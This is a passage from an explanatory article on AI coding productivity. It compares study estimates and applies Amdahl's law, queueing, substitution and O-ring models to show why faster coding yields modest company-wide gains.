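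The largest multipliers come from counting only the tasks that people gave to AI. METR examined 5,305 records of sessions in which seven of its staff used the agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same results by hand. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long as with Claude Code, depending on the person. The person with the highest multiplier usually had more than two agents running at once, while the others mostly ran one.

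These figures leave out everything the staff did without the agent. If someone codes with an agent for four hours at four times the normal speed and then spends four hours in meetings, they finish in eight hours what would have taken 20 without the agent, which is 2.5 times as much as before. The figures also include work that nobody would have done by hand. One staff member looked back at eight pull requests and judged that about half would not have existed without AI.

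JetBrains' engineers gave similar accounts. One described a problem "that would otherwise take weeks so we would never have picked it up". In the survey there, the typical coding agent user reported saving 10 hours in the past week, but 59 per cent said some of that week's work was experiments and learning that had not yet brought tangible value.

A hypothetical developer at the online shop works 40 hours a week, mainly on features and fixes. Colleagues would also like eight interactive sales charts, which would be nice to have but not very important. AI speeds up the features a little and the charts enormously.

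| Task | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Value of each | Number done without AI | Number done with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature or fix | 5 | 4 | 100 points | 8 | 8 |
| Sales chart | 10 | 1 | 30 points | 0 | 8 |

Without AI, the developer ignores the charts, because an hour on them yields 3 points and an hour on features yields 20. With AI, an hour on charts yields 30 points and an hour on features yields 25, so the developer does all eight charts and spends the other 32 hours on features. The value of the week rises from 800 points to 1,040, a multiplier of 1.3.

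The same week supports much more impressive claims. Each chart took a tenth of the time. If every item is one pull request, the developer produced twice as many. All sixteen items would have taken 120 hours by hand, so the developer can truthfully report working three times as fast. These three figures would be the same even if the charts were worthless and the value of the week's work had not risen.

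METR (2026) calls a chore of this kind a "Cadillac task", meaning one that someone does only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saving suggests. METR distinguishes the time saved on the old mix of tasks (1.25 in the example), the gain in value (1.3) and the time saved on the new mix (3). These run from smallest to largest whenever people choose their tasks well and know how much AI speeds up each one, under simplifying assumptions that *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out mathematically. The first METR trial gives some reason to doubt that developers meet this condition, since those who believe that AI saves them time when it doesn't will choose the wrong tasks.

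A similar calculation reduces one of the largest figures from any company. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked what this means for one person's research output. In the simplest version, output equals code to the power β times everything else to the power 1 − β, where β is the share of time spent coding before AI. If that share was one half and only the code increased, output rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

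Kwa then assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the result to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also needs nearly twice as many lines to do the same thing, the result falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree. The figure of one half is also a guess, based on what people he asked found reasonable.

### Where the studies agree, and who gains most

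The estimates are easier to compare as multipliers. A developer who saves ten hours in a 40-hour week does 50 hours' worth of work in 40, a multiplier of 1.25.

| Source | What it measures | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Speed on one simple task | 2.3 |
| Paradis and colleagues | Speed on one complex task | 1.3 |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Speed on the developers' own tasks | 0.84 |
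| METR, from August 2025 | Speed on the developers' own tasks, raw figures | 1.22 (returning), 1.04 (new) |
| Heilman and colleagues | Pull requests in the heaviest AI weeks | 1.4 |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Merged pull requests after adopting agents | 1.24 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Hours that agent users say they save | 1.25 |
| METR, survey | Value of work as people judge it | 2 |
| Kwa | Research output, inferred from volume of code | 2.5 |

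Every estimate of overall output since the summer of 2025 is above 1x, and none is close to 10x. The higher estimates depend on people's own judgement or on assumptions about what code is worth. The lower ones may be out of date or, in METR's case, leave out the people who gain most. None covers a period after the summer of 2026.

Researchers agree less on who gains most. In the early field experiments, less experienced developers gained more than their colleagues. At Microsoft in 2026, junior engineers and senior managers gained more than mid-level people, and recent hires and the longest-serving staff gained more than those in between. Murphy-Hill and colleagues are cautious about the figure for recent hires, because newcomers produce more as they settle in, whatever tools they have. Some Microsoft engineers expected agents to work best for senior people, who can divide up a problem and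 recognise a bad solution. At Google, developers who spent more of their day on code gained more from AI.

Practice with AI may matter more than experience in the trade. Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, watched four programmers of industrial robots work with and without an AI agent on two days, eight weeks apart. The agent made them more productive only on tasks that called for highly repetitive code. Their results with it improved by the second day, and success depended more on experience with AI than on experience with robots. This is weak evidence, because the study had only four participants and the agent's set-up was different on the second day. The agent also ran on a model small enough for the company's own server, because the customers' data had to stay in the building.

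How much AI helps may depend more on the kind of code than on the kind of developer. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reviews the conflicting results and conjectures that AI brings gains on new code that shrink or reverse on old and complex code. That would fit both the large gain on a simple web server and the slowdown in METR's first trial. METR's second trial fits less well, because the new participants had a raw gain of only 4 per cent, although some worked on smaller and younger projects, while the developers who returned to their large, old projects had a raw gain of 18 per cent. The conjecture may still be right, since the two intervals overlap widely and many of the most promising tasks are missing, but no study has yet tested it directly.

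## If everyone wrote code ten times faster, how much faster would the company be?

The company would probably be less than one and a half times as fast, if the rest of the work stayed the same. In recent surveys, developers spend between a tenth and a third of their time writing code, and faster coding does not shorten the meetings, specifications, tests and reviews that fill the rest. The company gains even less if the additional code overloads the people who check it. These estimates come from simple models that keep the steps from request to release fixed, so they leave out any gains from redesigning those steps.

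### The part that doesn't get faster

Suppose the online shop needs ten working days to take its repeat-order button from request to release, and coding takes three of them. If coding becomes ten times faster, it takes 0.3 days and the whole job takes 7.3, so the shop is 1.37 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the job would still take seven days, so no coding tool could make the shop more than 1.43 times as fast.

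This limit is Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described it in 1967 for computers that divide a calculation among many processors. Some of the calculation has to happen in sequence, and that part takes as long as ever, however many processors work on the rest. If a share f of the total time becomes s times as fast and nothing else changes, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

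As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). That limit is ten or more only if f is at least 90 per cent, and at exactly 90 per cent the faster part would have to take no time. To become ten times as fast overall, a company that speeds up 95 per cent of the work has to make that part 19 times as fast. If AI makes each step at most ten times as fast, the company has to speed up every step.

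Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* that at Microsoft, where most of them work, even a tenfold improvement in coding leads to only modest gains from start to finish. They offer this as an observation, not a measurement.

### How much of the week is coding?

For a large company, 30 per cent is a generous assumption. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 484 Microsoft developers about their previous working week. Coding new features took about 11 per cent of the week, slightly less than meetings and other communication at 12 per cent. Debugging took 9 per cent, designing systems 6 per cent and code review 5 per cent. Only 8 per cent of the developers invited completed the survey, and Microsoft was running a security campaign at the time, which may have taken time from other work.

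Other sources give similar figures. Developers report just one hour of coding a day, according to Amazon Web Services (Fortune, 2024). A 2024 survey by the research firm IDC, summarised by ITC.ua (2025), put application development at 16 per cent of working time, security at 13 per cent and deployment at 12 per cent. Microsoft puts writing new code at about 15 per cent across the industry, or 25 to 30 per cent including testing and debugging. Sonar's *How much time do developers spend actually writing code?* gives the highest figure, 32 per cent, which includes improving existing code.

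| Source | What counts as coding | Share of time | Overall speed-up if coding is ten times faster | Overall speed-up if coding is instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | New features | 11% | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Fortune | One hour in an eight-hour day | 12.5% | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Microsoft | New code | 15% | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| ITC.ua | Application development | 16% | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Microsoft | New code, testing and debugging | 25–30% | 1.29–1.37 | 1.33–1.43 |
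| Sonar | Writing or improving code | 32% | 1.40 | 1.47 |

Much of the spread comes from different definitions of coding. Some of these companies also have an interest in a low figure. Amazon published its figure of one hour a day while announcing an AI assistant that would take over documentation, testing and other work besides coding. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact share. The developers in *Time Warp* said they would ideally spend 20 per cent of their time on coding, and even in that ideal week, coding ten times faster would make them only 1.22 times as fast overall.

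The more AI has already sped up coding, the less there is to gain from speeding it up further. If coding took 30 per cent of the total time and then became ten times faster, it would take about 4 per cent of the new, shorter total. A second tenfold improvement would add less than 4 per cent to overall speed.

Developers' estimates of the time they save are hard to reconcile with these shares. In Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists*, 68 per cent of developers say AI saves them more than ten hours a week. If coding takes 16 per cent of a 40-hour week, it takes 6.4 hours, so AI can't save ten hours on coding alone. The survey asked about the whole working week, and AI may well help with documents and searches too. Developers may also overestimate the saving, as they did in METR's first trial.

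### Where Amdahl's law misleads

The surveys measure developers' working hours, but a customer who wants the button cares how many days it takes to arrive. If the request also waits ten days before anyone picks it up, the job takes 20 days, and coding is only 15 per cent of that. Coding ten times faster then cuts the total to 17.3 days, which makes delivery 1.16 times as fast.

Amdahl's law can also underestimate the gain, because some work does not grow with output. Suppose a developer spends 12 hours a week in meetings and 28 on features, and each feature takes three hours of coding and four of other work. The developer finishes four features a week. If coding becomes ten times faster, each feature takes 4.3 hours and the developer finishes 6.5 a week, or 1.63 times as many. Coding took 30 per cent of the original week, so Amdahl's law would give only 1.37. That figure is lower because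 it assumes that meeting time grows in proportion to the number of features.

Steps can also overlap. If the shop's lawyers need three days to approve the button's terms while a developer writes the code, faster coding alone won't bring the release forward. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, calculates that a twentyfold gain on a fifth of the work makes the whole only 1.235 times as fast, but adds that real workflows are not serial. It also notes that f, the share of the work that speeds up, rises when agents help with specifications, debugging and checking.

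A small company may start with a larger f. In Logic's *Your Team Uses AI. Why Aren't You 10x Faster?*, a co-founder of the six-person start-up, who previously directed engineering at Salesforce, Lyft and Twitter, estimates that coding is perhaps 20 per cent of the work in large companies. The co-founder writes that the share is much higher at Logic, partly because the staff sit within earshot of one another and have one short recurring meeting a month. A reader replied that large, old codebases create another kind of work, such as finding out what code does when the people who wrote it left long ago. If both are right, people with few colleagues and new code are the most likely to see very large gains, as Jan suspected.

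### Work piles up in front of the bottleneck

Under Amdahl's law, time saved on coding is available for the next step. But in many companies, different people do different steps at the same time, and the time a programmer saves does not necessarily help a reviewer. The slowest step then limits the pace of the whole process.

The management consultant Eliyahu Goldratt made this the core of his theory of constraints, which he presented in *The Goal*, a 1984 novel about a factory. He argued that saving an hour at the bottleneck saves the whole factory an hour, but saving one anywhere else only produces more unfinished goods. In software, the unfinished goods are pull requests waiting for review. In the earlier example, where developers with AI write 100 a week and their colleagues can review only 12, 880 are waiting after ten weeks. The reviewers would need well over a year to clear them, even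 if no new ones were added.

Goldratt's advice was to find the bottleneck, use it fully, slow the other steps to its pace and only then pay to expand it. Another step then becomes the slowest, as Logic's co-founder also warns. If the company doubles its review capacity to 24 a week but can test only 15, it delivers 15.

The company gains more if people can move to the bottleneck. If the developers and reviewers in the example are equal in number and everyone can do both jobs, they can spend most of their time reviewing and deliver about 21 pull requests a week instead of 12. That is roughly double the ten they delivered before AI, but far from ten times as many.

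### Colleagues take time too

Hiring more people to do the remaining work also adds work. Fred Brooks warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule now known as Brooks's law. Newcomers need training, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so there are 10 pairs among 5 people, 45 among 10 and 4,950 among 100.

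Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, combines Brooks's law with AI agents in a model of how long a project takes:

time = cE/n + (β + γτ)n

E is the size of the project, c is the human effort per unit of work, and n is the number of people, so cE/n is each person's share. The second term is coordination, which grows with n, the effort of coordinating with each colleague (β), and the effort of fitting everyone's output together (γ). That last effort rises with the amount each person's agents produce (τ).

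With Liang's illustrative numbers, a project without AI is quickest with 100 people and takes 100 units of time. With agents that make each person ten times as productive, the fastest team has 18 people and takes 55 units, so the project is only 1.8 times as fast. If the company kept all 100 people on it, the project would take 155 units, longer than without AI.

Although each project finishes only 1.8 times as fast, the company could complete almost ten times as many projects if it had enough independent ones. Eighteen people working for 55 units of time use about a tenth of the labour of 100 people working for 100 units, so the company could divide its staff into five or six teams. In Liang's model, coordination therefore limits the speed of one project much more than the output of the company. In practice, the gain depends on how independent the projects are, since teams that work on the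 same product still have to make their parts fit together. Liang's figures for coordination overhead are also assumptions that nobody has measured.

Liang mentions another way around the limit, Gustafson's law, which also comes from computing. People can use the extra capacity to do a bigger job with more routine work in it, rather than finish the same job sooner. They will get more done, but as with METR's "Cadillac tasks", the extra work may be less valuable.

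### How easily can code replace other work?

Economists have a more general formula for how inputs combine, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, use it to describe a job with two equally important tasks. With X and Y as the amounts of the two inputs,

output = (½X^ρ + ½Y^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is called "constant" because it doesn't change with the amounts of X and Y. Let X be code and Y the human effort of reviewing and releasing it. Both start at 1, so output is also 1. AI then raises X to 10 while Y stays at 1.

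If the two inputs are perfect substitutes, ρ is 1 and output is their average, (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5. This would describe two developers who build websites for separate clients, if one developer became ten times as productive. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of X times Y, and output rises to √10, or about 3.2. Below an elasticity of 1, the inputs are complements, so more of one adds little without more of the other. At an elasticity of 0.25, ρ is −3. Ten to the power of −3 is 0.001, so output is (0.0005 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.26. At an elasticity of zero, output stays at 1 because the inputs are useful only in pairs, like left and right shoes.

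| Elasticity of substitution | Output if code doubles | Output if code rises tenfold | Output if code is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1.5 | 5.5 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The elasticity matters far more for a tenfold gain than for a doubling. In every row but the last, doubling the code raises output by 21 to 50 per cent, while a tenfold increase raises it by 26 to 450 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.25, going from twice the code to ten times as much raises output by only another 4 per cent.

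Kwa's estimate for Anthropic's staff shows how much can depend on the elasticity. His simplest calculation, which uses the formula for an elasticity of 1, converts eight times the code into 2.8 times the research output. With the same equal weights and an elasticity of 0.25, eight times the code would give 1.26 times the research output.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) apply the function to software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Their data on GitHub developers suggest an elasticity of about 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. They also derive the ceiling in the table's last column. If code has weight θ and the elasticity σ is below 1, output can rise to at most (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)) times its old level, however much code AI writes.

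In their model, software passes through a series of layers, from lines of code to releases, and each layer combines the output of the previous one with new effort. A gain in coding therefore shrinks at each layer. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.25, ten times the code becomes 1.26 times the output after one layer, 1.10 times after two and 1.05 times after three. A tool that raised output by only 20 per cent just before the last layer would increase final output by 8 per cent, which is more than the tenfold gain in coding achieves after three layers.

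At an elasticity of exactly 0.5, the function gives the same results as Amdahl's law, with the weight of code in place of its share of time. An elasticity of 0.25 therefore gives a smaller gain than Amdahl's law. This may be because Amdahl's law lets people spend the time they save on the remaining steps, while Demirer and colleagues hold the effort at each later layer constant. They call this a significant simplification, because in practice developers would shift some of their effort to those layers, and more of the gain would reach the final output.

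The elasticity also depends on how a company organises its work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) derives the function from the way firms group tasks into jobs, and finds that its parameters reflect this grouping. A company that redesigns the steps may therefore have a different elasticity.

### Why a busy reviewer means a long wait

The calculations so far leave out the time work spends waiting for someone to become free. Pull requests arrive irregularly, and some take five minutes to review while others take an afternoon, so even a reviewer with time to spare will sometimes have several waiting.

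In the simplest queueing model, pull requests arrive at random, a single reviewer handles them one at a time, and review times vary widely around their average. The average wait before a review begins, measured in review times, is

ρ/(1 − ρ)

where ρ now stands for utilisation, the fraction of the reviewer's capacity that incoming work takes up. If an average review takes one hour and utilisation is 60 per cent, a pull request waits an hour and a half. If developers then submit half as many again, utilisation rises to 90 per cent and the wait to nine hours. So 50 per cent more pull requests make the wait six times as long.

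The wait grows so quickly because a reviewer can catch up only in idle time. At 60 per cent utilisation, 40 per cent of the day is available for working off a backlog after a busy morning, but at 90 per cent utilisation only 10 per cent is. If the number of pull requests rises by two thirds or more from the 60 per cent level, no idle time is left and the queue grows without limit. The formula assumes that developers keep submitting at the same rate however long the queue is, but in a real company some would presumably stop submitting or help with reviews.

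In *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, Farrag (2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers, which partly fit this account. Merged pull requests rose by 98 per cent and review time by 91 per cent, while the companies' delivery measures stayed flat. But reviewers evidently got through nearly twice as many pull requests, so a queue for review can't be the whole reason delivery didn't improve.

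### When AI saves time and lengthens the queue

AI may also change how much time reviewers spend on each task. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that handles tasks either by hand or with AI. With AI, a draft takes almost no human time, but someone has to review it. Some errors escape the review and come back later as rework for the same team.

In their main example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, every task needs half an hour of review, and in 15 per cent of cases an error escapes and costs about 2.3 hours more. The average is 0.5 + 0.15 × 2.3, or about 0.85 hours, so AI saves 15 per cent of the human time. To find out what happens to the queue, Bartolucci and Vivo use a classical formula for the average wait:

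wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m/C

Here m is the average human time per task and C is the team's capacity, in hours of attention per hour. Utilisation, ρ, is the number of tasks arriving per hour times m/C. The new quantity, c², measures how much the human time varies from task to task, and is its variance divided by the square of its average. If c² is 1, the middle factor is also 1 and the formula is the same as in the simplest model. In the example, c² is 0.10 by hand and 1.25 with AI, where a few tasks take several times as long as the rest.

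Variation in task length makes waits longer, because a three-hour repair delays every task behind it, while a quick review doesn't shorten any wait if no other task has arrived yet. Suppose the team works on one task at a time and a task arrives every two hours on average. Tasks wait 33 minutes when the work is done by hand and 42 minutes with AI. AI saves nine minutes of work per task, but the longer wait cancels that saving, so tasks are finished no sooner.

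AI shortens the average wait once the manual team is above about 76 per cent utilisation. At 90 per cent, the wait is almost five hours by hand and just over three with AI, because tasks take less time on average and the team is further from overload. The example is weaker evidence of a slowdown than the paper's subtitle, *When Faster Tasks Slow Down the Workflow*, suggests. Counting both waiting and working time, AI never makes the example's average task more than about a minute slower. The slowdown would be serious only if errors escaped more often or took longer to repair.

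But these comparisons use the same number of incoming tasks with and without AI. Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge that AI may attract more work by making requests easier to submit. If the manual team was at 60 per cent utilisation and AI brings in 50 per cent more tasks, the average wait rises from 50 minutes to more than three hours, even though each task takes less human time.

### When AI can rescue an overloaded team

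If work arrives faster than a team can handle it by hand, AI helps only if it reduces the total human time per task. The condition is

review time + (chance that an error escapes × average rework) < time by hand

Even if an AI tool writes a feature in seconds, it makes an overloaded team's problem worse when people need longer to check and repair the feature than to write it themselves. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) finds a similar pattern in earlier studies of coding assistants, with gains where checking takes little work and losses where it takes a lot.

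The team also has to use AI for enough of its tasks to keep up. Suppose 11 one-hour tasks arrive every ten hours, and the team has ten hours to do them. If AI saves nine minutes per task, the team must use it for more than 61 per cent of the tasks to save the extra hour. If 12 tasks arrive, they take 10.2 hours even when the team uses AI for all of them, and the queue keeps growing.

### Why overloaded reviewers check less

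One might expect reviewers to be especially careful when a lot of AI-written code arrives. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a sensible reviewer may do the opposite, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. They assume that a reviewer can tell from a quick look how likely a draft is to contain an error, and then chooses how long to check it. A longer check makes it less likely that an error escapes, but each additional minute catches less than the one before. The reviewer should check a draft only if its probability of error exceeds

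θ/(κK)

where θ is the cost of delaying other work by spending an hour on review, K is the loss if an error escapes, and κ is the reviewer's skill at finding errors.

Suppose an escaped error costs $1,000, κ is 2 and an hour of delay costs $100. The reviewer should then check every draft with an error risk above 5 per cent, and spend about an hour on a draft with a 40 per cent risk. If the queue grows and an hour of delay now costs $400, the threshold rises to 20 per cent, and a draft with the same 40 per cent risk gets only 21 minutes.

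The harm from delay in turn depends on how congested the team is. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's calculations, risky drafts become more common while the number of tasks stays the same. The extra checking and rework lengthen the queue, and the threshold rises from 11 to 33 per cent. Reviewers therefore let through more doubtful drafts when such drafts are more common. For some values, the equations have several solutions, including some with long queues and little checking.

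Checking less makes sense for the company only if the reviewer takes the full loss from errors into account. If the errors mostly harm customers or another department, the reviewer has a reason to check even less, and AI will seem to save more time than it does.

Bartolucci and Vivo's numbers are illustrations, not estimates from a company's records. Their model also treats all tasks as alike, holds the AI's quality constant and assumes that careful review makes errors rarer but not less serious. If reviewers catch the worst errors first, fixing the rest will take less work than in the example. Perhaps most importantly, the model assumes that the whole team shares one pool of attention. In a real company, AI may take over drafting from junior staff while adding to the work of the few senior people who can judge the result, so the junior staff could have time to spare while the senior people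 fall behind.

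## What does the O-ring theory say about improving every worker?

Under the O-ring theory, a company that makes every worker a little more reliable gains more than the sum of the individual improvements. But the gain is limited, because no product can be better than flawless. A company that keeps making the same product can become ten times as productive by making fewer mistakes only if at least nine in ten of its products fail now. Unlike the models of bottlenecks and queues, which deal with how much work people get through, the O-ring theory deals with how well they do it, so it bears more on the value of what a company delivers than on the volume.

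### One bad seal

The theory is named after the O-rings on the space shuttle Challenger. As Dutt recounts in *How to AI?*, the shuttle had thousands of components, but it disintegrated 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 because these seals malfunctioned in the cold. The economist Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) models products for which a mistake in any one of many tasks can destroy most of the value. For instance, clothes with slight flaws sell at half price, and a company with excellent design, manufacturing and accounting can still fail because of bad marketing.

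In Kremer's formula, the qualities of all the tasks multiply:

expected output = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Making the product takes n tasks, each done by one worker. B is the output per worker when everyone works perfectly with one unit of capital, k is the amount of capital, and α sets how much extra capital adds to output. A worker's quality, q, is the share of its maximum value that the product keeps, on average, after that worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 could mean that the worker ruins one product in twenty and does the rest perfectly, or that the worker always reduces the product's value by 5 per cent. Kremer assumes that one worker's mistakes don't depend on another's.

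Within one such chain of tasks, extra workers can't make up for poor ones. According to Kremer, a restaurant can't replace a good chef with two mediocre ones, and the same is true of a football team and its quarterback. A second mediocre chef can cook more dinners but can't make them any better.

The online shop's repeat-order button fits the formula if customers give up on it whenever any part goes wrong. The button is then useless if the specification doesn't cover sold-out items, however good the code is, or if the code orders the wrong size.

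### Why good workers end up together

Suppose two companies each need a coder and a tester. One coder and one tester have a quality of 0.9, and the other coder and tester have a quality of 0.6. If each company hires one good worker and one poor one, each produces 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, for a total of 1.08. If one company hires both good workers and the other hires both poor ones, they produce 0.81 and 0.36, for a total of 1.17, which is 8 per cent more from the same four people.

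Competition for staff leads to the second arrangement. The company with the good coder gains 0.27 by hiring the good tester rather than the poor one, while the company with the poor coder would gain only 0.18, so the first can offer the good tester higher pay. Kremer shows that if employers can see how skilled people are, each company ends up with workers of equal skill. He points out that McDonald's doesn't hire famous chefs, that Charlie Parker played with Dizzy Gillespie, and that secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks.

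Small differences between people then become large differences between companies. If a product takes ten tasks, a company whose workers each get their task right 95 per cent of the time delivers roughly ten times as many sound products as one whose workers manage 75 per cent. Yet nobody in the first company is close to ten times as good as their counterpart in the second. This could help explain why Jørgensen's most productive software company did 18 times as well as the least productive, and why Bernhardsson suspects that most of a 10x engineer's advantage comes from the team and the company.

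Kremer mainly wanted to explain gaps between countries. He cites Gregory Clark's finding that in the early twentieth century, one New England cotton worker did as much work as nearly six workers in Greece, Japan, India or China using the same equipment. In the podcast episode *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, the economists Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell find the theory more convincing for companies than for countries, where institutions and natural resources also matter. Even for teams, the theory has exceptions. Fradkin observed that basketball's superstars are spread across many teams, and the two agreed that stars can get in each other's way.

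### Gains compound, up to a ceiling

If each of ten workers gets a task right 95 per cent of the time, 60 per cent of the products are sound (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Raising one worker to 99 per cent increases output by 4.2 per cent. Raising all ten makes 90 per cent of the products sound and increases output by 51 per cent, which is more than the 42 per cent from adding up ten separate gains.

The extra gain arises because each worker's improvement makes the others' improvements more valuable. Raising one worker from 95 to 99 per cent saves 2.5 products in every hundred when the other nine are at 95 per cent, but 3.7 when they are at 99 per cent, because the other nine then spoil fewer of the products that the first worker gets right.

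Perfect work by everyone would bring output to only 1.67 times its starting level, since 60 per cent can't rise above 100. For a tenfold gain, no more than one product in ten can be sound at the start, which with ten tasks means that each worker succeeds less than 80 per cent of the time. Longer processes leave more room:

| Number of tasks | Sound products if each task is right 95% of the time | Sound products at 99% | Multiplier from 95% to 99% | Multiplier from 95% to perfection |
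|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 61% | 7.9 | 13 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 62 | 169 |

The large multipliers in the lower rows apply to companies that could hardly exist. A firm that had to throw away more than nine products in ten would go bankrupt, add checks or make something simpler. Kremer allows for simpler products by letting companies choose how many tasks their product involves. For example, a maker of video recorders could build a plain $150 player or an $800 machine with a timer, a remote control and automatic removal of advertisements.

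This choice also lets a company get past the ceiling, because better workers can attempt more complicated products. Suppose the value per worker of a flawless product grows with the square root of the number of tasks. The most profitable product then has about 10 tasks if workers are right 95 per cent of the time, and about 50 if they are right 99 per cent of the time. The company with the better workers still loses about 40 per cent of its products, but it produces 2.3 times as much value per worker, compared with 1.5 times if it had kept the old product. Even so, a tenfold gain would require cutting the error rate about a hundredfold, from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent. The square root is only an illustration, and customers may value complexity in software more or less than that.

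Better workers also justify more expensive equipment, because they waste less of it. If α is one third and the company can rent more capital at the same price, raising every worker from 95 to 99 per cent multiplies output by 1.9 instead of 1.5, and raising them to 100 per cent multiplies it by 2.2 instead of 1.67. Part of that gain pays for the equipment.

### One weak task among ten

If instead nine workers are right 99 per cent of the time and the tenth only half the time, about 46 per cent of the products are sound. Making the nine perfect raises the share to 50 per cent, which increases output by 9 per cent. Raising the tenth worker's success rate from 50 to 75 per cent brings the share to 69 per cent, which increases output by half. The tenth task is a weak link, meaning the task done worst, and improving it raises output most.

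An AI tool can therefore help 90% of a company's staff but barely affect what the company delivers. If developers already write good code but nobody understands what customers need, better code won't help much.

However, the multiplying formula is less extreme than the name "O-ring" suggests, because a 1 per cent improvement in any worker's quality raises output by 1 per cent, whether the worker is good or bad. A weak task matters so much because it has far more room to improve.

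In the strict version of the theory, output depends only on the weakest worker. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* assumes a structure of this kind. Making the nine good workers perfect would then add nothing, while raising the tenth to 75 per cent would still raise output by half. The two versions differ most when everyone improves together. If all ten workers go from 95 to 99 per cent, output rises by only 4 per cent in the strict version, compared with 51 per cent in Kremer's, where the improvements compound.

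In Kremer's version, poor work on a few tasks also gives everyone less reason to train. He imagines that quality halves in two tasks throughout an economy, say machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75 per cent, and so does the reward for skill in any other task. An AI system that restored quality in two such tasks would make skill in the remaining work more valuable.

### More code with more mistakes in it

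The ceiling applies only to quality. In Kremer's model, a company can repeat the whole process as often as it likes, so doubling the workers in every task doubles output at the same quality. If AI let every worker handle ten times as many products without making mistakes more often, output would rise tenfold. If only the coder got faster, each product would still need the other nine tasks, so Amdahl's law would limit the gain.

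AI may also raise the volume of code while lowering its quality. Suppose the online shop builds ten features a month, each with ten tasks that workers get right 95 per cent of the time, so about six are sound. AI then doubles the amount of code, but only 80 per cent of it is right. If everyone else can keep up, the shop builds 20 features, of which ten are sound, about 1.7 times as many as before. If the others can't keep up, the shop still builds ten features and only five are sound.

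The number of finished features has to rise by at least 19 per cent to make up for the worse code, because the old quality divided by the new is 0.95/0.80, or 1.19. In the earlier example, developers wrote ten times as many pull requests but reviewers could handle only 20 per cent more, so this fall in quality would cancel nearly the whole gain.

Kremer's formula can also understate the damage from bad software, because it treats a ruined product as worthless but never as harmful. A faulty feature may charge customers twice or expose their addresses. Suppose each failed feature costs the shop as much as a sound one earns. Before AI, six sound features and four failures leave a net value of about two sound features. With AI and colleagues who keep up, the shop builds twice as many features, but about ten are sound and nearly as many fail, so the net value falls almost to zero.

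Mistakes do less damage if someone catches them early. Kremer describes how one of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would add the face and hands only if the figure was acceptable. Spoiling the face does more damage than spoiling a blank canvas because it wastes all the earlier work. Suppose a product is worth $100 after an early stage and $1,000 after a late one, and the company has one worker who succeeds 90 per cent of the time and one who succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Putting the better worker last is worth $81 more per pair of tasks than putting them first.

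By the same logic, a software company should use an unreliable coding agent for first drafts and keep its most reliable people for the last steps before release. This works only if those people notice a bad draft before building on it. Rembrandt could see a badly painted figure, but a fault in code may stay hidden until a customer finds it.

### Where two mediocre workers equal one good one

Plenty of work isn't all-or-nothing in this way. Garett Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* divides an economy into O-ring work, such as making microchips or arranging large mergers, and "foolproof" work, such as gardening, house cleaning and basic accounting. Two mediocre gardeners can do as much as one excellent gardener. Lawyers work in both sectors. Jones writes that no number of weak lawyers could arrange a merger between two giant companies, but in a country town one Harvard graduate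 may take a third of the cases while a dozen lawyers from lesser schools share the rest.

Pay draws less skilled people towards foolproof work. In that work, someone who is 90 per cent as good as the best workers produces 90 per cent as much and earns 90 per cent of their wage. In O-ring work with two tasks, two such workers would produce only 81 per cent as much as two of the best.

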